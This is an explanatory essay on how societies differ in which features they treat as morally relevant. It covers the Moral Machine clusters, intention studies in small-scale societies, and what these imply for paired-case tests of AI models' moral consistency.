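# Cross-cultural variation in which features people treat as morally relevant, and what it means for testing AI models

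## Paired moral tests and the claim that a feature does not matter

Societies can differ in which features of a situation change people's moral judgments. Whether someone meant to cause a harm, whether the victim was a relative, or whether a superior gave the order may affect the judgment in one society but not in another. Societies that agree a feature matters may still disagree about how much. Psychologists and anthropologists have long studied these differences. They now also matter for testing AI models, because one common test of a model's moral judgment is to change a supposedly irrelevant detail and see whether the answer changes.

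Suppose a woman on a bus sees a man in a blue shirt drop his wallet as he gets off. She uses the cash in it to pay her overdue electricity bill, replaces the money when her wages arrive a week later, and then returns the wallet to the man, using the address on his identity card. A model is asked whether she acted wrongly. If it answers yes when the shirt is blue and no when the shirt is green, it has made a mistake that probably no one would defend. If the shirt stays blue but the man is her brother instead of a stranger, a model that switches from yes to no has also changed its verdict after a single edit, but plenty of people would defend that change, and some would make it themselves.

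A *paired case* is two versions of a moral case that differ in one feature, both given to the same model. A *verdict flip* is a change in the model's verdict between the two versions.

### The inference from a flip to an inconsistency

Scoring a verdict flip as an error takes an argument:

1. The two versions differ only in feature F.
2. F is morally irrelevant in this case.
3. The model's verdict changed.
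4. Therefore the model is inconsistent.

Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, use reasoning of this kind in a benchmark of 1,000 short moral cases. They compare the moral features a model lists before and after distracting material is added, and look for stability "under changes that should not matter morally". Comparing a model with itself means nobody has to decide the right answer. This is useful because moral questions rarely come with an answer key, human raters are expensive, and using one model to grade another assumes the grader has the ability being tested. But a good score doesn't establish moral sensitivity. As Kilov and colleagues acknowledge, a model that returned the same template for every case would be perfectly stable and have no moral sensitivity. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) measures consistency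 by whether judgments flip when the order of presentation is reversed, and uses other tests for whether a judgment is valid.

Running a model once on each version of a text is not enough to show that an edit changed the verdict, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. If a model answers "wrong" 95% of the time to the same text, two independent runs will disagree in 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%, of trials. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured this background noise in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They took 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and gave them to four models released in 2024 and 2025. Small surface edits, such as a change in the weather or an extra inconsequential sentence, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. The same models disagreed with themselves on 4% to 13% of cases when nothing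 had changed, so most of those flips are not evidence that the edited details mattered to the verdict.

The premise that the versions differ only in F can also be false, because readers infer things that the text leaves out. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold the same conflicts from another point of view, and 24.3% of verdicts flipped. They suggest that a change of narrator acts as a cue about the social situation. In the wallet case, someone who excuses the woman for using her brother's money may think kinship unimportant in itself but assume that he would have said yes. For that reader, the versions differ in how likely the brother is to have consented. A reader from a family in which siblings keep their money strictly apart may not make that assumption, so the two readers have judged different facts.

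The remaining claim, that F is morally irrelevant (the *irrelevance premise*), is a moral judgment, so running the model cannot establish it.

Logic alone does not establish that a feature is irrelevant either. Most moral philosophers accept a principle called supervenience. *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016) describes it roughly as the view that two cases cannot differ morally without some non-moral difference. A model that condemned the woman in one run and excused her in the next, on an identical text, would violate this principle. But the two versions in a paired case always have a non-moral difference, by design. Supervenience therefore permits a different verdict for the brother, and also for the green shirt, so it does not settle which differences matter morally.

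A demand for consistent principles doesn't settle the matter either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of someone who applies "don't lie" to friends but not to strangers. That person is inconsistent, but someone whose principle is "don't lie to your friends" can consistently lie to strangers. One could seriously object that the second principle is not impartial, but that is a different objection from inconsistency. Similarly, a model might consistently follow the rule that one may borrow without asking only from close family. Critics who called the rule unfair would have to argue for impartiality between relatives and strangers, a moral position that many people reject in at least some cases.

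The legal scholar Peter Westen pointed out that "treat like cases alike" has no content until some outside standard determines which cases are alike. He concluded that lawyers should give up the language of equality altogether. Even if one doesn't accept that conclusion, his point applies to paired moral tests, because the person who writes the pair supplies the standard.

A test could try to make its assumptions about which features matter explicit by telling the model which moral theory to use. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) describes a study that fixed both the underlying scenario and the school of thought and still found inconsistency across closely related cases, at a rate of 78% in the most extreme settings. The study used few scenarios, but cultural disagreement is less of a problem for this kind of result because a theory fixed in advance can largely determine which features count.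 However, this kind of test measures whether a model can apply an assigned theory, and most people who ask for advice do not assign one.

### Relevance varies from case to case

The irrelevance premise needs the words "in this case" because a feature can matter in one setting and not in another. A shirt's colour is irrelevant in the wallet case but may be highly relevant at a funeral. Time of day, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva list as a trivial detail along with location and weather, would matter in a story about eating in front of a colleague who is fasting until sunset.

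A factor that makes no moral difference in one pair of cases may make a difference in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) reports that Shelly Kagan calls overlooking this the "additive fallacy". James Rachels, for example, imagined a boy lying unconscious in a bathtub and a cousin who will inherit if he dies. In one version the cousin turns on the tap and drowns him. In the other the water is already running, and the cousin lets it rise. Rachels saw no moral difference between the two and took this to undercut the general distinction between killing and letting die, but that distinction may still matter in other cases. Similarly, agreement that kinship is irrelevant when a judge sentences a thief is no evidence that it is irrelevant when a sister borrows from a wallet. Some philosophers, called particularists, go further and doubt that morality rests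 on general principles at all, but the point about paired cases does not depend on that doubt.

### What people do and what they ought to do

Sometimes the test's author alone judges that the varied feature is morally irrelevant. It is better to ask a *validation panel*, a group of people who judge, before anyone uses the test, whether the feature matters morally. The panel may be two experts or several hundred members of the public.

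"Relevant" has two senses that are easy to confuse. A group *treats a feature as relevant* if changing it, with all else fixed, changes the group's moral judgments. This is a fact about the group that an experiment can establish. A feature is *normatively relevant* if it ought to affect the verdict, whatever people think. Most cross-cultural research measures which features groups treat as relevant, whereas a panel gives its opinion about which features are normatively relevant.

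People sometimes treat a feature as morally relevant when it is not. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) cites findings from moral psychology that the smell of cinnamon rolls or the level of background noise can shift people's moral judgments. If so, those people treat the smell as relevant, though nearly all of them would be embarrassed to learn it. The paper also describes 60 "moral distractors", emotionally charged pictures and stories with no bearing on the case, which could shift models' judgments by over 30% even in unambiguous scenarios. People in any culture are unlikely to defend those shifts, so paired cases are strongest with material like this. A whole society can also ignore something that ought to count, as slaveholding societies ignored the suffering of slaves.

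Neither a population's reaction to a feature nor a panel's vote settles whether the feature is morally relevant. That depends on whether anyone can give reasons. A *defensible difference* is a difference in verdict for which there are reasons that a careful person could accept, even if a given panel rejects them. For example, "He is her brother, and in their family money is shared" might justify a different verdict, but "His shirt was green" would not. Harder cases need criteria of their own, but the concept already helps identify two ways a test can go wrong. A *false inconsistency* occurs when the panel called a feature irrelevant and the test scores a flip in the model's verdict as an error, although the flip is a defensible difference. A *false insensitivity* occurs when the panel said a feature must matter and the test scores an unchanged verdict as an error, although leaving the verdict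 unchanged is defensible.

### Presence, direction and weight

Groups can differ over a feature in more than one way. In this example, which uses invented figures, researchers put both versions of the wallet case to four groups and record how many people say the woman acted wrongly.

| Group | Owner is a stranger | Owner is her brother | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| B | 80% | 30% | −50 points |
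| C | 80% | 70% | −10 points |
| D | 80% | 90% | +10 points |

*Presence* is whether the difference is nonzero. Kinship is present in the judgments of B, C and D, but not A. *Direction* is the sign of the difference. Groups B and C are more lenient when the owner is a brother, while D is harsher, perhaps because its members think betraying family is worse than wronging a stranger. *Weight* is the size of the difference, and B gives kinship five times as much weight as C does. Philosophers similarly describe reasons as having a valence (for or against) and a weight that circumstances can raise or lower.

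Only disagreement about whether a feature matters at all directly contradicts the premise that it is irrelevant. A panel from A will call kinship irrelevant, sincerely and perhaps unanimously, and a test based on that judgment will mark down any model that answers as most people in B do. If B's leniency is defensible, that result is a false inconsistency. If the test-maker instead recruits from B and requires the verdict to change with kinship, the test may record a false insensitivity for a model that answers like A.

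Disagreement about direction is less of a problem for this test. Both C and D think that kinship matters, so a panel from either group would refuse to call it irrelevant, and the paired case would never enter the test. The disagreement would undermine a different kind of test, one that expects the verdict to become milder. But averages can mislead here, because pooling C and D in equal numbers gives an average difference of exactly zero even though both groups treat the feature as relevant.

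Differences in weight are mostly harmless to the premise too, unless the panel is asked a coarse question. Some people in C will say that kinship matters, but most will say that it would not change their verdict, since a large majority condemns the woman either way. If the test-maker takes that "no" to mean that kinship is irrelevant, a model that gives kinship the weight it has in B will change its verdict between the two cases and lose marks, even though B and C differ only in how much kinship counts.

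Large surveys often vary many attributes at once and report an *average marginal component effect* (AMCE), which is the average change in the probability of a choice when one attribute changes and the others vary at random. Its direction and size make it convenient for comparing groups. But an AMCE averages over cases as well as people, so an attribute with a value near zero may still matter in some cases. Comparing groups also requires *measurement equivalence*, meaning that a question or scale measures the same thing in the same way in each group.

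### Countries and cultures

The groups in such comparisons are usually countries, because survey data are usually organised that way, but a country is only a rough stand-in for a culture. Elbæk, Mitkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective socioeconomic status and income inequality are associated with self-reported morality*, analysed answers from 50,396 people in 67 countries on four measures, including how central morality is to a person's self-image and how wide a circle of beings deserves moral concern. After adjusting for age, gender, perceived social status and national income inequality, only about 4% to 12% of the remaining variation lay between countries. The rest lay between people in the same country. Some of that is measurement noise, and the survey collected ratings on a scale rather than judgements about specific cases, so the figures do not carry over directly to the wallet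 case. They are still a reason to expect a lot of disagreement among the people covered by any national average.

Some of the variation follows social lines, such as education. The LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026) summarises a study by Cindel White and Michael Muthukrishna that compared nearly 270,000 people in 95 countries. In Russia, for example, university graduates were far more like Americans in their values than people with little schooling were. Psychologists call the populations that supply most of their samples WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). A panel of graduates from ten countries may be more WEIRD, and more alike, than the list of countries suggests.

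If a model's verdict changes with a feature that a panel has declared irrelevant, the model may be inconsistent, or it may have given an answer that people outside the panel could defend. This also raises the question of who should sit on the panel when people all over the world use the model.

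## Country clusters in the Moral Machine data

The largest dataset on how people in different countries weigh the features of a moral case comes from a website about self-driving cars. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, analysed 39.61 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries and territories, each about a car with failed brakes that was bound to kill someone. The researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters, called Western, Eastern and Southern. These clusters are limited evidence that a panel from one part of the world will misjudge which features matter elsewhere, because almost all the differences behind them are in how much weight people gave a feature, and the dilemmas gave visitors no way to say that a feature should not count at all.

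### The website and its dilemmas

The Moral Machine went online in June 2016, at first only in English and later in nine other languages. Visitors saw pictures of two possible crashes involving a self-driving car. In one, the car stayed on course and killed one group of characters. In the other, it swerved and killed the other group. Visitors answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on the outcome they preferred. They could not answer that both outcomes were equally bad or that the car should choose at random.

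Each group had one to five characters, drawn from a set of twenty that included a baby in a pushchair, an elderly woman, a male doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The team studied nine attributes. Six described the characters: species (humans or pets), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. Three described the situation: whether the car had to swerve to spare the group, whether its members were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

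Each session had 13 dilemmas, two for each of the six character attributes and one entirely random. The dilemmas testing age, for example, set younger characters against older ones. The situational attributes varied at random in all 13. With about 26 million possible dilemmas, a visitor was very unlikely to see the same one twice.

Unlike a paired case, a Moral Machine dilemma varies several features at once. One group might be younger, crossing on a red light and safe only if the car swerved, so a single answer doesn't show which of these details mattered. Separating them takes a great many answers. The design also had gaps. Every death was certain, and the team did not vary the visitor's relationship to the characters, so the data contain nothing about kinship. (A separate part of the site posed three classic trolley problems, which the article leaves aside.)

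### Calculating the effect of one attribute

For each attribute the researchers estimated an AMCE. In simplified notation, the AMCE for age is

AMCE = Σ [P(spared | younger, r) − P(spared | older, r)] × p(r)

where *r* is one combination of all the other details in the dilemma, *p(r)* is how common that combination is, and the sum runs over all combinations. In other words, the AMCE is the average of the differences found in each setting.

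Here is a small example with invented figures. Half of the age dilemmas have one character on each side, and half have five.

| Setting | Younger group spared | Older group spared | Difference | Share of dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One character a side | 80% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| Five characters a side | 70% | 30% | 0.40 | 0.5 |

The AMCE is 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.50. If three quarters of the dilemmas had five characters a side, it would fall to 0.45, even though respondents would answer each dilemma the same way. The mix of dilemmas therefore affects the result. The real site showed dilemmas without crossing signals more often than those with them, and the researchers reweighted the answers to correct for this.

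The worldwide AMCE for age was 0.49. In the dilemmas that tested age, a younger group always faced an older one, so the probabilities of sparing each group add up to one. An AMCE of 0.49 therefore means that respondents spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%. The same conversion, (1 + AMCE) / 2, works for any other attribute whose two values always face each other.

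The size of these effects partly reflects that pairing rule. The site later added some dilemmas with similar groups on both sides, such as men against men. In their supplement, Awad and colleagues explain that giving these dilemmas equal representation would roughly halve the effects of species, age, gender, fitness and status. For example, when both groups are the same age, respondents must spare one and sacrifice the other, so half of the groups are spared. Averaging 74.5% with 50% gives 62.25% for the young, and averaging 25.5% with 50% gives 37.75% for the old. The difference drops from 0.49 to 0.245, even though nobody's attitude to age has changed. Comparisons between countries are less affected than the absolute figures, because the same generator produced the dilemmas for visitors everywhere.

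The method also assumes that answers don't depend on earlier dilemmas or on which outcome appears on the left. The researchers estimated the effects separately for each of the 13 positions in a session and each side of the screen. The estimates differed only slightly and never changed direction.

### Preferences worldwide

Respondents most strongly favoured humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. They had weaker preferences for pedestrians crossing legally, characters of higher status, fit characters and women. Their two weakest preferences were for pedestrians over passengers and for letting the car stay on course. The preference for staying on course had an AMCE of 0.06, which corresponds to a split of 53% to 47%.

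The main analysis measures status only by comparing executives with homeless people, so a respondent who would treat a teacher and a cleaner alike could still contribute to the effect. In a separate comparison of single characters, visitors were more likely to spare the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman than any other character. The criminal ranked second to last, below the dog and above the cat.

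Among the 492,921 people in the analysis who filled in an optional survey, age, gender, education, income, politics and religion each had only small effects on the nine preferences, and none reversed a preference. For instance, men favoured sparing women, though less strongly than women did.

The features that Moral Machine visitors treated as relevant differ from those an official body had recently judged normatively relevant. In 2017, a German government commission on automated driving proposed rules for unavoidable accidents. The rules gave human life priority over animal life, as most visitors did, and left open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. But they prohibited any distinction based on personal features such as age, which was one of the three strongest influences on visitors' choices. If the commission had served as a validation panel, it would have called age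 irrelevant, and a model that chose as most visitors did would have scored lower on a test built on that judgment. Awad and colleagues do not think policymakers have to follow the public here, though they warn of a backlash the first time a car sacrifices children.

### Sorting countries into clusters

The researchers compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. Country samples ranged from 101 to 448,125 people. They calculated nine AMCEs for each country and converted each to a z-score by subtracting the average across countries and dividing by the standard deviation. A z-score of −1 on age means that the country's preference for the young is one standard deviation weaker than average.

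Each country then had nine scores, and the researchers measured the Euclidean distance between each pair of countries, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in their scores. Two countries that differ by one standard deviation on all nine attributes are √9 = 3 units apart. Two countries that differ only on gender, by three standard deviations, are also 3 units apart, so the distance alone can't be used to tell whether countries differ on many attributes or just one.

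The countries were grouped using Ward's method, which starts with each country in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the variation within clusters. The result is a tree with three large branches near the top.

| | Western | Eastern | Southern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical members | North America, much of Europe | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Latin America, France, French overseas territories |
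| Sparing the young | Intermediate | Weakest | Strongest |
| Sparing higher status | Intermediate | Weakest | Strongest |
| Sparing humans over pets | Stronger | Stronger | Weakest |
| Sparing women | Weaker | Weaker | Strongest |
| Sparing the fit | Weaker | Weaker | Strongest |
| Staying on course | Strongest | Weaker | Weaker |
| Sparing those who cross legally | Similar | Similar | Similar |
| Sparing pedestrians | Similar | Similar | Similar |

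The cluster names describe their members loosely. When Awad and colleagues cut the same tree into nine clusters instead of three, Turkey, Azerbaijan and the Philippines shared a cluster with Peru and Argentina. Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic joined France, Morocco and Mongolia. India was with Iran, Egypt and Armenia, while Brazil was with Russia and Poland rather than its Spanish-speaking neighbours.

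### Which countries have which preferences

The table gives the main correlations that Awad and colleagues report between national characteristics and these preferences. Spearman's ρ compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no association.

| Country characteristic | Moral Machine measure | ρ | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Sparing more characters | 0.50 | 87 |
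| Individualism | Sparing the young | 0.43 | 87 |
| Rule of law | Sparing those who cross legally | 0.30 | 122 |
| GDP per person (log) | Sparing those who cross legally | 0.34 | 110 |
| Income inequality | Sparing higher status | 0.41 | 98 |
| Women's health and survival relative to men's | Sparing women | 0.29 | 104 |
| Cultural distance from the US | Distance from the US in the nine preferences | 0.49 | 72 |

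The researchers suggest explanations but do not claim to have established causes. Collectivist cultures emphasise respect for older people, which could weaken the preference for the young. People who live with weak institutions see rules broken more often and may be more tolerant of a pedestrian who crosses on red. The effect is modest. Respondents in a country one standard deviation higher on rule of law favour legal crossers by about 3.4 percentage points more. Respondents favoured women more strongly in countries that do better on women's health, a measure that combines life expectancy with the sex ratio at birth, which falls where parents abort or kill girls.

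The link between inequality and status is harder to interpret. Perhaps people who live with large gaps between rich and poor come to accept them in their moral choices. But the supplement also suggests that wealthier people were over-represented among respondents, especially in unequal countries. If so, the correlation could partly reflect better-off respondents favouring characters like themselves, and it would be weaker evidence of the moral views of the country as a whole.

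The association with cultural distance is probably the best evidence that the differences between countries are real. The measure of cultural distance comes from the World Values Survey, which has nothing to do with cars, so random noise in the Moral Machine data would not correlate with it. Still, a regression on cultural and geographical distance from the United States accounts for only about 18% of the variation in Moral Machine distance across 65 countries, so a country's general values are a weak predictor of how its respondents will choose in these dilemmas.

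### Why a low score does not mean irrelevance

The published cluster profiles use standardised scores, which are easy to misread. A country with a low score on age has a weak preference for the young compared with other countries, but the preference may still be strong in absolute terms.

Suppose the average country has an AMCE of 0.49 for age, with a standard deviation of 0.05. (The standard deviation is invented for illustration.) A country two standard deviations below the average has an AMCE of 0.49 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.39, and its respondents spare the younger group 69.5% of the time. Suppose also that the average AMCE for gender is 0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.07. A country two standard deviations below that average has an AMCE of −0.02, and its respondents spare women 49% of the time. Both countries have a z-score of −2, but age has a large effect on people's choices in the first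 country, while gender has almost none in the second.

Other ways of rescaling cause the same problem. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) adapted the dilemmas to test language models, using scores that run from 0 for the country with the weakest preference to 1 for the country with the strongest. For sparing more characters, Japan scores 0.00 and the United States 0.68. Even so, Japanese respondents spared the larger group around 70% of the time, and Americans around 77%. These percentages are estimates from the supplement's plots, where the AMCEs for this attribute run from roughly 0.40 to 0.60, which puts Japan at about 0.40 and the United States at about 0.54. Ng and Kasneci warn against reading a score of 0 as indifference, because every country in the ranking favours the many, the young and those of higher status on balance,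 and the countries differ in how strongly they do so.

The plots also show roughly where countries differ in direction. For six attributes, all 130 countries are on the same side of zero, since the plotted values start at about 0.40 for age and number, 0.30 for species, 0.25 for legal crossing, 0.20 for status and 0.05 for fitness. The scales for gender, pedestrians and staying on course start at zero, so a few countries could be at or slightly below it. Gender does seem to have exceptions, since Awad and colleagues write that respondents favoured female characters in "nearly all countries", but they don't name the others. Values so close to zero could also be noise, particularly in countries with small samples.

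The Moral Machine provides no example of a country whose respondents ignored age, number or status when they had to choose. Evidence that societies disagree about whether a feature matters at all would have to come from other features or other kinds of study.

Differences in weight can still produce opposite verdicts when two features conflict. For example, people in two hypothetical countries might decide whom to spare by adding up points. The first country gives three points for being young and two for an extra life, and the second reverses those values. If the choice is between one adult and two adults, both countries spare the two. If the choice is between one child and two elderly people, the first country spares the child, by three points to two, while the second still spares the pair. As with group C in the wallet case, a careless test-maker could conclude from this unchanged verdict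 that people in the second country consider age irrelevant, even though they also favour the young.

### Who visited the website

The visitors chose to take part and were not a representative sample of any country. Demographic information is available for about 586,000 of the 2.3 million users, and 27% of those were women. Most users had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. White and Muthukrishna's work on education suggests that graduates in different countries resemble one another more than less educated people do. If so, the Moral Machine may understate the differences between whole populations.

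Awad and colleagues tested how much the skew mattered for the United States. They divided the American respondents into 300 possible groups by age, gender, income and education, then reweighted the answers so that each group counted in proportion to its share of the population in census data. They left out twenty groups that had no respondents, which made up less than 4% of the census sample. The reweighting, called post-stratification, left the direction and order of the effects unchanged except for the small preference between pedestrians and passengers.

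That is reassuring about the overall pattern in one country, but it is weaker evidence about differences between countries, because the researchers didn't repeat the check in the other 129. Reweighting also assumes, for example, that a 60-year-old woman on a low income who visits the Moral Machine website thinks like women of her age and income who never would. The researchers call this a strong assumption, and it seems especially doubtful in places where few such women are online.

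Small samples are also a problem. If each of the 101 respondents in the smallest sample completed one session, they answered 202 dilemmas about age in total. With a true AMCE of 0.49, the standard error would be about 0.06, and chance alone could easily move the estimate by 0.1 in either direction. The full range of age effects across countries in the supplement's plots is not much more than 0.2. For the United States, with 448,125 respondents, the same calculation gives a standard error below 0.001. The clustering still gave both countries the same influence, so the position in the tree of a country with very few respondents may be mostly due to chance.

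### How firm the clusters are

Standardising the scores also affects which countries cluster together. The AMCEs for staying on course differ between countries by less than 0.1, while those for species differ by around 0.4. After standardisation, both attributes have the same spread and count equally towards the distance between countries. This makes sense if the aim is to compare whole profiles, but differences of a few percentage points in a very weak preference can then help move a country to another cluster.

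The choice of Ward's method is also open to some question. The researchers compared it with two other ways of building the tree, complete linkage and average linkage, and with K-means, which divides the countries directly into a chosen number of groups. They used two indices that measure how compact and well separated the clusters are. On the Calinski–Harabasz index, Ward's method scored better than the other two trees for fewer than 20 clusters but worse than K-means. On the silhouette index, average linkage scored best for fewer than ten clusters, and Ward's method did better than average linkage only with more clusters. Ward's method was therefore not the best on either index at three clusters, the number that became famous. The indices don't show how many countries would change clusters under another method, but they give no special support to a division into exactly three.

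The researchers also compared their nine-cluster version with the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which sorts countries into groups such as Confucian, Protestant Europe and Latin America. About 59% of the countries belonged to the most common cultural group in their cluster. When each cluster had to correspond to a different cultural group, 54% matched. Both figures were far higher than for 1,000 random groupings, so the clusters are clearly related to culture, though around four in ten countries did not fit.

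Language doesn't seem to explain the clusters. The dilemmas were presented mostly in pictures, and visitors saw a written description only if they asked for one. When the researchers excluded people who had read a description, the clusters were much the same, with small changes among the countries linked to France. Spain is also outside the Southern cluster, which includes most of Spanish-speaking America.

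The broad gradients, such as the weaker preference for sparing the young in much of East Asia, look more dependable than the borders between clusters. Recruiting a panel from one country per cluster would mean treating countries in the same cluster, such as Turkey and Peru, as interchangeable.

### When people can choose equal treatment

The most important criticism of the study is that it forced people to choose. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that people who must choose between men and women cannot show that they would rather ignore gender. To test this, they recruited 1,174 people in the United States and 1,178 in the United Kingdom, roughly matching each population on age, gender and ethnicity. They asked separately about each of the nine attributes except species. Half of the participants, chosen at random, had to say which group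 a self-driving car should save. The rest could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally.

With a forced choice, the results closely matched the worldwide pattern from the Moral Machine. This is evidence that the pattern does not depend on who happened to visit the website, although data from two rich English-speaking countries cannot confirm the differences between clusters. When participants were also given the option of equal treatment, it was the most common answer for every attribute except number. For example, 87.7% would save women over men when they had to choose, but 97.9% chose to treat them equally when they could.

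Random assignment makes these two figures comparable. If the 97.9% who favour equality simply picked at random when they had to choose, at most 0.979 × 50% + 2.1%, or about 51%, would have saved the women. The actual figure was 87.7%, so most of the people who think a car should ignore gender must also lean towards women when forced to pick. They may use gender only as a tiebreaker, when they have to choose.

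In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected to Bigman and Gray's wording. The first two options said that the car would "kill" one group and save the other, while the third spoke only of treating lives equally. A car that kills children and elderly people indiscriminately also treats them equally, but that description sounds much less appealing. Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In a second study, with 843 Americans, their third option said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. As Awad and colleagues point out, the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. But it remained very high for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). The exception was lawfulness, where 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed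 the law. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred to allow on the road a car that considered only things like the number of people, rather than one that also considered age, gender and status. The wording clearly affects the size of the result but cannot explain most of it.

The reply also argued that Moral Machine visitors could treat people equally by ignoring age and deciding on other grounds. If everyone had done this, the AMCE for age would have been close to zero. That is correct, but the AMCE is an average, so it can be well above zero even if many people ignored age. An AMCE of 0.49 would result if 49% of respondents always spared the younger group and the other 51% ignored age. It would also result if every respondent spared the younger group about three times in four.

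Awad and colleagues had better evidence in some unpublished data. After a session, visitors could open a page with nine sliders and set how much each attribute should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. On that page, 585,531 people moved at least one slider. Their settings matched the strong preferences for humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. For gender, fitness, pedestrians and staying on course, the most common setting was equal treatment, consistent with the weaker effects in the dilemmas. The sliders and the dilemmas clearly conflicted only on status, where visitors had favoured executives over homeless people in their choices but most often set the slider to equal treatment.

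However, each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's own choices, not at the midpoint, and people tend to stay near a number they have just seen. This makes the agreement on age less convincing, but the result for status more convincing, because visitors had to move the slider away from its starting point to reach equality. The reply also reports the same pattern when the analysis is limited to the people who moved each slider.

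This disagreement affects how to ask a validation panel about a feature. Most people in Bigman and Gray's samples would say no to "Should it matter whether the victim is a man or a woman?", which resembles the question they were asked. But the victims' gender would change the same people's choices if they had to pick one. They aren't mistaken about their own views in either case, because they are first saying what should count and then showing what does count under pressure. A model that has to choose between two victims is in the same position as people who have to pick one.

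The criticism also leaves two possible explanations for the main difference between the clusters, which is that respondents in the Eastern cluster favoured the young less than respondents elsewhere. Nearly everyone there may give age a little less weight. Or more people there may think age should not count at all, while those who do count it care about it as much as people in Mexico or France. Only the second would be a difference over whether age is relevant, and only for some of the population, but both would produce the same AMCE. Bigman and Gray sampled only two Western countries, and the reply pools slider responses from all over the world, so neither shows which explanation is right.

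## Intention, means and physical force across societies

The Moral Machine study found no country whose respondents ignored age, number or status. Intention is the best-known candidate for a feature that some societies do ignore. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested whether people in ten societies judge a deliberate harm more severely than the same harm done by accident, and found cases in which intention seemed to make no difference. Psychologists had widely assumed that it mattered everywhere. Together with later work, these results support the narrower claim that people in every society studied so far consider someone's reasons when judging some acts, but that the weight they give those reasons varies widely and can fall to about zero for a particular act in a particular place.

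### Deliberate and accidental harm in ten societies

Two of the ten societies, Los Angeles and the Ukrainian village of Storozhnitsa, were Western. The other eight were small-scale societies, ranging from hunter-gatherers to herders and gardeners. The 322 participants listened to short stories about a man who struck someone in the face, took another person's bag, poisoned a village's water or ate a food his community disapproved of.

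Each story had several versions. In one the man took the bag on purpose, and in another he mistook it for his own. Two more left out whether he meant to take it. In one of these he had seen expensive things in the bag, which gave him a motive to take it, and in the other he had seen that it held nothing of value, which gave him a motive not to. Motive and intention had similar effects, so Barrett and colleagues combined them into a single comparison of high and low intent.

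Each participant heard either the deliberate or the accidental version of each of the four acts, so different people judged the two cases in each pair. With an average of 32 participants per society, only about 16 heard each version, which makes the result for any one act in any one society imprecise.

Participants rated how bad the act was, whether the man deserved punishment and what others would think of him. Across all societies and acts, high intent multiplied the odds of a harsher rating by five. For example, if half of the participants rated an accident as "bad" or worse, five in six would rate the deliberate version that way. The multiplier was 20 for theft and 7 for poisoning, but only 1.5 for eating the disapproved food.

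In *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment*, Curtin, Barrett and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the data and expressed the difference between high and low intent in standard deviations of the severity ratings. The table combines their figures with the original findings.

| Society | Country | Effect of intention on severity |
|---|---|---|
| Storozhnitsa | Ukraine | 1.80 standard deviations |
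| Los Angeles | United States | 1.35 standard deviations |
| Sursurunga | Papua New Guinea | 0.85 standard deviations |
| Karo Batak, Martu, Shuar, Tsimane | Indonesia, Australia, Ecuador, Bolivia | Between the extremes |
| Hadza | Tanzania | Between the extremes overall, but little or none for theft and poisoning |
| Himba | Namibia | No significant overall effect |
| Yasawa | Fiji | 0.08 standard deviations |

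### Which excuses people accept

In a second set of stories, one man always hit another on purpose, but his reasons varied. Nearly everywhere, people excused him if he was defending himself, or if the other man stood between him and a bucket he needed to put out a fire. Participants in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa even tended to praise self-defence. The team collected no answers to these stories from the Himba, so the finding covers nine societies.

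Societies agreed much less about honest mistakes and mental illness. In one story, the man believed that he was stopping a fight, but the two people were only playing. His mistake greatly softened judgments in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, but not at all in Yasawa. The same was true when the man had a history of mental illness. No society was more lenient toward a man who hit a weak person because he sincerely believed that it would toughen the person up.

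Yasawans may have accepted some excuses and rejected others because bystanders can see an attacker or a fire but not a mistaken belief. If so, they could excuse self-defence by judging the situation alone, without considering what the man was thinking. Their answers about self-defence would then be weaker evidence of concern with mental states than they first appear.

### Did the Yasawans ignore intention?

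The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubted that the ratings showed much about moral judgment. In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* (2016), on the website Cognition and Culture, he pointed out that the Yasawans had judged all four acts equally mildly, whether deliberate or accidental. Perhaps they thought that pointing to the middle of the scale was the proper answer. He also doubted that words such as "bad" and "punishment" mean nearly the same thing in every language. In addition, the theft in the story took place between strangers, whereas almost everyone in a Yasawan village knows everyone else.

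Clark Barrett replied in the comments that experienced ethnographers had helped design and translate the stories at each site. Ratings of badness, punishment and reputation were also correlated, as one would expect of moral judgments. But he accepted that some or even all of the variation could come from people understanding the stories differently.

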